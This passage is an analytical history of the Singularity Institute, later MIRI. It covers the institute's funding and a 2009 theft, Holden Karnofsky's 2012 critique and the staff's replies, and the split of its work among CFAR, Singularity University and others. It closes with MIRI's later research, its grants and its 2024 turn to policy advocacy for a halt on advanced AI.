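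All this cost about $500,000 a year. Four full-time salaries came to $226,000, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The Fellows programme cost $15,000 a month, or $180,000 for a full year, which would have left roughly $94,000 for everything else. The institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, and Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of it, or between 36% and 50%. The institute therefore still depended heavily on one donor more than eight years after the Atkinses' money ran out.

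### The case for mixing

The Summit could attract donors, the essays could attract recruits, and both could help pay for research that hardly anyone else would fund. The staff told Karnofsky that the Summit made a small profit and that the Fellows programme had almost paid for itself in donations. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director that November, later gave the example of Tomer Kagan, who came to the institute through the Summit and became a donor and board member. At least four of the major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

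The Singularity Institute also had hardly anyone to share the work with. In 2006 FHI was small and wrote little about AI, and the Future of Life Institute did not exist. The Singularity Institute had to find an audience, recruits and money for AI safety itself.

A conference that breaks even still takes months of staff time to organise. If the four full-time employees had each given half their time to events and training, the institute would have lost the equivalent of two full-time staff, even if the events made a small profit. That would have been worthwhile only if the events brought in people or donations worth more than the work those two could have done.

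A donor might also find that money given for research had paid for something else. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a reader asked how he could know he wasn't just funding "a bunch of movement-building". Another replied that movement-building was progress for this institute, since part of its mission was to persuade people not to do something very dangerous. Someone then objected that nobody likely to build an AI soon seemed to have changed their plans. The best counterexample anyone offered was Moshe Looks, who led a general AI team at Google and, according to Muehlhauser, was now quite concerned about safety.

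### Where the forms got in each other's way

In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky said he could see few achievements that would impress an outsider, such as patents or inventions that people would pay for. The staff were unsure they should aim for those, because spreading knowledge generally useful for building AI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission. Karnofsky answered that people with rare insight into AI ought to be able to produce something harmless along the way, such as software for translation or speech recognition. The staff broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing it.

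Such caution makes sense for a secret AI team but is awkward for a research institute, which needs outsiders to believe in its work. The institute had also been inconsistent about it, since until 2010 it had supported Goertzel's work on OpenCog, whose code anyone could download.

When Karnofsky pressed the staff about the lack of results, they said they had done "a lot of changing paths". They thought Flare, for example, could have become impressive if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. Dropping a bad project is sensible, but an organisation with three purposes may rarely finish anything, because it always has something else to move on to.

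The publicity did little to help the researchers win over scientists. Karnofsky observed that many impressive people had loose ties to the institute, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. As some LessWrong users had feared, the alarming claims that attracted supporters also raised doubts among the academics the researchers were asking to read their papers.

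In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. The stolen amount appears in the *Timeline*, which cites the institute's tax return for that year, and in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012. Muehlhauser once dated the theft to 2010, which was probably a slip.

Amy Willey, who had started as an intern that September, noticed the discrepancies. By the end of the year she was chief compliance officer, and by 2012 the institute had won court judgments for much of the money.

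The board discussed whether to tell anyone about the theft. One person present, probably Yudkowsky, recalled that they expected donors to punish them for it but reported the theft anyway. They did not want a secret that others could expose, they thought they owed donors the truth, and he had read that people who embezzle from charities typically rob several before one goes to the authorities. Reporting the theft was honest and protected other charities, but in the summer of 2012 the institute's accounts were still unaudited and it was still looking for a bookkeeper.

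The institute had kept adding programmes without adding people to check the money, and it had ignored its own accountant's recommendations. Mixing the three forms doesn't cause theft, though, and a single-purpose charity can also be careless.

### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell (2010) said that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but called the risks of AI enormous and worth serious discussion. Two years later Karnofsky explained at length why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He spends much of the essay disputing its ideas about AI, and the rest considering whether it was a good organisation to support, whatever one thought of those ideas.

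One of his complaints was that the institute said it wanted to build a Friendly AI, or to develop theory that would help others build one, but seemed to spend most of its time on other things. Its staff wrote for LessWrong and trained people in rationality, and Yudkowsky was apparently concentrating on books for general readers. The institute published little for the number of people it employed.

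One possible reply was that improving the public's reasoning would eventually bring the institute better support. Karnofsky answered that if this was now the institute's core activity, it had to show that it knew something special about reasoning. He had enjoyed nearly all of Yudkowsky's essays, but he did not think they showed such knowledge. He compared them to essays about what makes a good basketball player, which can be pleasant and accurate even if the writer cannot play. A successful business, a major prize or a clear invention would have impressed him more.

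He also thought the institute avoided tests of its own work. He saw its new strategic plan as an improvement, but thought the goals were either basic, like designing a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers. Karnofsky wanted charities to create tests that they could clearly fail, because the people they hope to help don't give them the kind of signal that a company gets fairly soon from customers who do or don't want its product.

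Karnofsky's remarks about endorsements weaken the case for combining the three kinds of work. Supporters often mentioned Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. After watching both speak at the Summit, he suspected that they disagreed with those views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from openness and strong institutions. Perhaps they supported the institute because they liked the Summit. If so, the conference had attracted money and famous names without winning either man over to the research, and the institute might lose their support if it ever gave up the conference.

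Some supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered, because even a tiny chance of saving humanity would be worth the money. He rejected this argument, and so did the institute, whose staff had told him in 2011 that they did not rely on it. Both sides therefore agreed that the institute had to show it was competent.

He advised people who cared about such risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund (an account for making grants to charities later) and wait for something better. He thought withholding donations would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving. But he praised its people for sincerely wanting to help and for caring more about being right than being polite, and he expected the new leadership to improve things.

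### The replies

Muehlhauser read a draft before publication. He generally agreed that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong for reasons the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing.

He also said that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and almost no record of what its large projects cost. It had published very little in peer-reviewed journals. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

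By May 2012 the institute had a strategic plan and a donor database, staff kept logs of their work, and three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts. Muehlhauser said that these remedies were all in a *Dummies* guide to running a non-profit.

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more money than the institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, because most of them had cost very little. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant that donations had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser. He said he had known that he could not run it himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, someone who was evidently Yudkowsky added that he had never claimed to be a good manager and had therefore kept looking for others to do that job.

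I find this believable, but it doesn't excuse the board. Yudkowsky was a director for the whole period, and a director doesn't need to be good at management to ask whether a charity has an auditor.

A reader with experience of several non-profits thought the institute's troubles were ordinary. He had watched two Wikimedia organisations and a music association take years to turn from groups of enthusiasts into professional charities, and everyone involved had felt stupid afterwards. But the institute's leaders claimed to reason unusually well and proposed to build the most dangerous machine in history, so a defence that would be fair for an average charity doesn't help them.

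Muehlhauser also argued that the institute was better placed than others to reduce AI risk. FHI had Oxford's credibility and published more, while the Singularity Institute could take on unusual projects that a university would refuse. He thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had donors, supporters and experience.

Karnofsky replied that the answers made the institute's mission sound very broad, and that a broad mission calls for a higher standard. If a group says it will solve one technical problem, a donor can find out who else is working on it and later check whether the group has solved it. A group that promises to reduce AI risk by whatever means seem best offers much less to check, so donors have to trust its people more. The Singularity Institute was asking for this trust with little in its record to justify it.

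Wei Dai asked him to describe an organisation that would meet this higher standard, and to say how likely it was to appear within five or ten years if donors put their money aside. This was a good question, because a donor who waits for an excellent organisation may wait until it is too late, and nobody can build one without money. But the institute could make itself easier to trust by promising less, and it was already starting to do so.

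### Taking the institute apart

The separation began before Karnofsky's essay appeared. The institute's strategic plan had already called for a new organisation to teach rationality, and on 8 May 2012, three days before the essay, the institute announced the formal establishment of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to take over that work. Karnofsky's critique probably strengthened the case for narrowing the institute's focus.

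Vassar left during 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that searched the medical literature for wealthy patients. His Persistent Problems Group would have done something similar for the public. The institute held its last Summit that October and sold the event to Singularity University, a company in California that ran courses on new technologies. The sale included the name "Singularity", so the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. Michael Anissimov, who had worked on its publicity for most of the years since 2004, left the same month. In April MIRI announced it would do more mathematics and less public outreach.

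| Work in 2011 | Who had it by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|
| Teaching rationality | CFAR |
| The Singularity Summit | Singularity University |
| Building a community of supporters | Mainly CFAR and the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Research on strategy | Mainly FHI |
| Mathematics of Friendly AI | MIRI |

Muehlhauser gave his reasons in an October 2013 discussion, transcribed as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). For most of its history MIRI had worked on strategy, community-building and rationality training, which other groups were now doing. He also thought that technical work attracted more capable people than strategy research did and was better received by academics. He suspected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people who had tried to design a safe system.

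Yudkowsky's simpler reason was that he did not think civilisation was dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He did not expect to make a careless AI project safe by handing it a set of results 30 years later, because a project had to be careful enough from the beginning. He said the AI need not come from "MIRI's basement", but he was gathering people to do the research rather than to influence others. Although MIRI now looked like a research institute, its co-founder still thought of it partly as a small team.

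Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own AI or produce knowledge that anyone could use. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. He also argued that researchers have the least technical work to do if developers are willing to build in safety from the start, but that persuading all those developers takes much more outreach. MIRI was cutting its outreach even though its approach needed a lot of it.

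Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked about a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years by statistical learning, without anyone fully understanding how it worked. He doubted that an AI containing such a part would necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable with a learned part that only formed beliefs about the world, but much less comfortable with one that chose how the system should change itself. He did not think anyone could add safety to a whole system built without it. Since then, AI companies have mostly built systems by statistical learning and tried to make them safer afterwards, so Amodei's question was closer to the problem the field would face.

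### What the narrower institute achieved

MIRI hired several researchers in March 2014, and in 2015 it could send specialists in an unusual kind of mathematics to the Puerto Rico conference. In September 2016 its researchers published *Logical Induction*, a paper of about 130 pages on how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved. This was the kind of finished technical result Karnofsky had been unable to find in 2011.

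The *Timeline* also counts how often the institute's new name appeared on Google Scholar. There were 29 mentions in 2013, 61 in 2014, 93 in 2016 and 128 in 2017, and the yearly number then stayed between 117 and 138 until 2023. The count includes mentions by critics, but academics were at least no longer ignoring MIRI.

Outside judgements of the research were mixed. When Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky helped to create, made its first large grant to MIRI in August 2016, it recognised MIRI's contribution to AI safety but had doubts about its technical approach. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at the foundation, later published a critique of MIRI's main research programme and suggested that teaching AI systems to learn from human behaviour might be more practical. The foundation's much larger grant of 2017, spread over three years, came after both this critique and *Logical Induction*.

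Within five years of advising donors to withhold their money from MIRI, Karnofsky was helping to run one of its largest funders. The funding is good evidence that MIRI had become a better organisation, but weaker evidence that its mathematics would make AI safe, because the foundation had said that it wasn't convinced. Muehlhauser had also joined the foundation in 2015, so it knew MIRI better than most funders would, and was perhaps more sympathetic to it.

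More than 300 individual donors also gave over $2.5 million to MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser, with nearly a third coming from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Two years later, its fundraiser raised only $601,120. MIRI attributed the drop partly to lower cryptocurrency prices and its 2018 decision to keep much of its research private.

MIRI kept the benefits of combining these activities after it separated them. In the summer of 2015 it ran a fellows programme with CFAR that brought in several staff, and from 2018 the two held workshops for computer scientists. MIRI could recruit through an organisation that specialised in teaching without managing the teaching itself. However, some of its donors and researchers had first heard of it through the essays, the novel and the Summit. If it had been a purely mathematical institute since 2000, it might not have survived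 long enough to specialise.

The research remained fragile. In 2017 MIRI cut back a machine learning programme because two researchers had left and another had taken leave. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, reported that some of the work begun in 2017 had gone more slowly than expected.

### The return to the public

By 2023 MIRI's leaders had concluded that if AI development continued, the default result would be human extinction. In January 2024 they announced that they now prioritised policy and public communication over research. They wanted an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better and could prevent their misuse.

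MIRI's communications strategy, published that May, was to speak bluntly to policymakers and the public rather than organise grassroots supporters. The new governance team sent comments to the US government on AI models that anyone can download, and to the United Nations on international rules. In June the researchers who had continued the older mathematical work left to work independently. They included Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*.

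This reversed an argument Muehlhauser made in 2012. When a reader of *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* suggested that governments might ban dangerous AI research, he answered that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, but AI research requires only "a few computers". Nobody could tell from outside whether those computers were running anything dangerous, and the rewards for cheating would be huge.

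In March 2023 Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* that governments shut down the large clusters of computer chips used to train the most powerful AI systems and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. Such clusters are much easier to find than the few computers Muehlhauser had in mind. But Muehlhauser's objection still partly applies, because better algorithms let people do more with less hardware, which is why Yudkowsky wanted the limit to fall over time. If it had to fall far enough, inspectors would eventually have to look for fairly ordinary computers, so a halt might last for years but not for ever.

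Karnofsky had anticipated part of this in 2012. He wrote that if reckless people were racing to build powerful AI, they would not stop to use anyone's theory of friendliness, and the right response would be security measures to prevent them from launching their AI. MIRI's leaders reached a similar conclusion after a decade of work on the theory.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The title makes a stronger claim than many people worried about AI would, since they would say only that a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough to act.

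Some of them disagreed in public even before the book. After Yudkowsky gave a gloomy podcast interview in February 2023, the researcher Quintin Pope disputed his case point by point in a long reply. Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's first mathematics workshop, published a list of where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. A politician who hears specialists disagree may decide to wait. MIRI argues that waiting is a mistake, but the less certain the specialists sound, the harder it is to persuade a government to give up a valuable technology.

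In 2026 MIRI is still a charity in Berkeley, and no government has adopted the halt it wants. A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, and its call attracted far more signatures than MIRI has ever had supporters. The book may have helped attract them, but nobody has shown that it did.

MIRI again combines research with public campaigning. Its activities fit together better than they did in 2011, when Yudkowsky was writing about rationality, Vassar was planning a panel on diet and the institute hoped to build an AI one day. The governance team now works out how a halt could operate while other staff argue for one, and MIRI no longer has to keep a design secret from the people it is trying to convince.
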